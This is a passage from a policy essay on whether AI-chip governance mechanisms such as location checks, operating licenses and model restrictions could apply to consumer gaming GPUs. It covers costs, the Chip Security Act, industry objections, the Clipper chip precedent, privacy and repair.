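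An enclosure would raise the price of a cheap card by a larger percentage. Götte and Scheuermann's mesh-monitoring circuit needs less than 10 euros of parts, but that is nearly 4% of the price of a $300 card. The manufacturer would also have to pay for the mesh, a battery, assembly and cooling that works through the enclosure. The same parts would hardly affect the price of an RTX 5090.

Replacing failed cards might cost more than the added parts. If dead batteries and false alarms disabled 1% of cards a year, and the manufacturer replaced them for seven years, replacements would add about 7% to its costs, which alone exceeds the 5% tolerance.

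Gamers would probably accept a smaller price increase than data centers would. A company that installs flexHEG might get export licenses more easily or win customers who want proof of how it handles their data. A gamer would be paying more for a card that does less, without those benefits. Many buyers would choose an unrestricted card if another manufacturer sold one, so even a 1% price increase would probably require a law that covered every seller.

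### What the Chip Security Act would cover

No US law requires any of these protections on gaming cards. The closest proposal, the Chip Security Act, is about where exported AI chips end up and does not regulate which models they run.

The original *Chip Security Act* (Cotton, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on covered chips before export. It defined those chips by export-control category and had no exemption for consumer products. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that the October 2023 export rules already covered certain consumer GPUs. These included the RTX 4090, so the bill could have reached the most powerful gaming cards. The bill would also have required a study of ways to verify workloads and to change how illegally acquired chips function.

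In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga offered a later, much narrower version of the Act as an amendment to the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) excludes products that their makers do not design or market for data centers, and exempts chips inside the United States. It does not direct the department to require kill switches, or to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It omits the study of workload verification, but the department would still examine ways to prevent tampering and unauthorized use.

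An exporter might not have to change the chip, because the amendment lets the department accept location checks based on signal delay, on-site audits, or regular confirmation from a trusted company that every chip is accounted for. The department would have a year to issue a final rule. It would then study stronger mechanisms and could require them up to two years after finishing that study, so tamper protection might not become mandatory until about four years after the Act passed.

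The exemption depends on how a company designs and markets a product, so the Act would probably cover the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition but not the RTX 5090, which uses the same die. Workshops that rebuild gaming cards for AI servers would therefore start with chips that nobody had to track.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Act in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported. By November the Senate's defense bill included it along with two related measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

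Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to put all three measures in the final defense bill. Eastland's sources said the measures had changed very little, so the exemption for gaming cards has probably survived. Congress had not passed the bill as of December 5, but it has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

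Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the Act, wants to go further. In 2025 he told Reuters about a plan to stop chips from starting up without a proper export license. Infobae, relaying *MIT Technology Review*, reports that he will introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to have licenses to operate. He has not published its text, so its effect on gaming cards is unknown. If the bill used the 2025 export categories without Huizenga's exemption, it could cover the fastest gaming cards.

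### The industry's objections and Nvidia's tracking rule

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposes the Act. In March 2026, it called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that they could undermine global trust in American chips (SIA, 2026). In a letter, CCIA and other industry associations asked Congress to evaluate the technology with the National Institute of Standards and Technology before requiring anything. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that the required mechanisms could give attackers a way in.

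The claim about feasibility is weak for location checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, points to working prototypes on H100s and to Nvidia's description of software-based checks as "technically feasible to develop." It also objects to the demand that developers validate the technology worldwide before Congress requires it, because they would have to deploy it to validate it. Infobae reports that Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately agreed that the company could comply, but they never put this in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

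The security objection is more serious, because one mistake in a compulsory feature could let attackers compromise every covered chip. Huizenga's amendment tries to address this by requiring the department to study whether stronger mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities. The objection is stronger against licenses and model bans than against location checks, because a flaw in a license check could stop a chip from working, while a flaw in a location check might reveal where it is.

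Nvidia made tracking with Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some overseas neoclouds on November 30, 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia has given no start date, according to TecnoAndroid.

As TecnoAndroid points out, a chip's location does not show who is using it, because a company can rent computing power abroad without importing anything. Nvidia will therefore also apply the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules worldwide. The rules took effect on November 19.

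This makes it hard for Nvidia to argue that tracking is infeasible in data centers, but it provides little evidence of how well tracking works against a customer who cheats. It also relies on a business relationship that Nvidia does not have with gamers.

### Backdoors and trust

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20, a data-center chip designed for the Chinese market. US lawmakers had recently proposed tracking exported chips, and Transformer suggests this added to Chinese concerns. Nvidia replied that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways to get in) and should never have them.

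Each side had something to gain, since China wants its companies to use Chinese chips and Nvidia wants foreign customers to trust Nvidia's. Nobody has published evidence of a kill switch in an Nvidia GPU, but outsiders can't rule one out because much of the firmware is secret. Nvidia could also add a restriction at any time with a signed update. It has already sold gaming cards that limited how fast they could mine cryptocurrency.

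Transformer points out that checking a chip's location by signal delay requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. An operating license or a ban on certain models is different because it would let someone other than the owner stop the card from working, even if the manufacturer documented the control publicly. Nvidia's objection is therefore much stronger against mechanisms that could enforce model-level restrictions than against the Chip Security Act.

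The best-known failure of this kind is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency designed in the early 1990s to encrypt phone calls. The government kept a copy of each chip's key so that investigators could listen in, and split that copy between two agencies as a safeguard. Both agencies belonged to the same government, and few buyers trusted the arrangement. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could prevent investigators from listening in. Each call carried a block of data that identified the key, but the block's checksum was only 16 bits. A user could try random blocks until the chip accepted one, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and investigators then couldn't find the right key.

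CNAS contrasts the Clipper chip with the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones and computers. The Secure Enclave helps control which firmware and operating systems a device accepts, but people tolerate it because it also protects their data and makes stolen phones less useful. Security hardware on a graphics card would be more widely accepted if it also helped the card's owner, for example by keeping private documents safe from malware while an AI model read them. The same hardware could still block models the owner wanted to run, which would remain unpopular.

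### Open designs and shared keys

Publishing the design would let independent experts look for backdoors. An essay from IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a three-year program, costing about $30 million, to openly develop hardware for checking AI workloads. The program would produce a working prototype and common standards, and leave production to chip companies. That seems a modest price for finding out whether the hardware works, although the essay covers AI data centers and does not address the cooling and storage problems of home cards.

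Even with an open design, someone must decide who controls the rules. Petrie and Aarne propose shared signatures for updates, and the number required could depend on the type of update. For example, a card could install a security fix with signatures from two of five parties but require all five for a new restriction. Owners would then get urgent fixes quickly, even if new restrictions took much longer to approve.

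Petrie and Aarne say that an update could change the rules for approving later updates, so five parties could undo this protection by agreeing to hand all control to one. A card for the public would need some rules that no update could change. The choice of parties matters at least as much as their number, as the Clipper chip showed. Five agencies of one government would protect owners less well than a group that included a foreign regulator, a consumer organization and a rival manufacturer.

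### Privacy, repair and cards already sold

A card that sends reports about itself also reveals information about its owner. Each message exposes an internet address, and a unique key lets the recipient link all messages from the same card. If the reports identified the AI models being run, they could reveal that someone had used one trained for medical or legal advice. Huizenga's amendment would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Extending that rule to gaming cards would create a register of private households.

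Designers can reduce what a card reveals. IFP suggests checking data on the device and sending out only the result. Security chips in ordinary PCs also support anonymous attestation, which proves that a message came from a genuine chip without revealing which one. But strong anonymity would make it hard to refuse a license to one particular owner, because the licensing authority couldn't tell cards apart.

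Repair creates a similar conflict. The component pairing that O'Gara and colleagues suggest would stop workshops from moving a GPU to a new board, but it could also stop an owner from replacing a broken part. A 2024 Oregon law restricts manufacturers from using software to make devices reject working replacement parts. A pairing rule for graphics cards would probably need an exemption from such laws, or a way for independent repair shops to register new parts, which would also be useful to the workshops.

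The hardest case is a restriction added by update after people have bought their cards. Sony did something similar with the PlayStation 3, which originally let owners install Linux. Sony removed that option in an April 2010 update, and owners who refused the update lost access to its online games. Sony later settled a class action over the change. Hackers also responded by putting far more effort into the console, and within a year they had worked out one of Sony's private signing keys from a mistake in how it generated signatures. That key let them sign their own software for consoles already sold.
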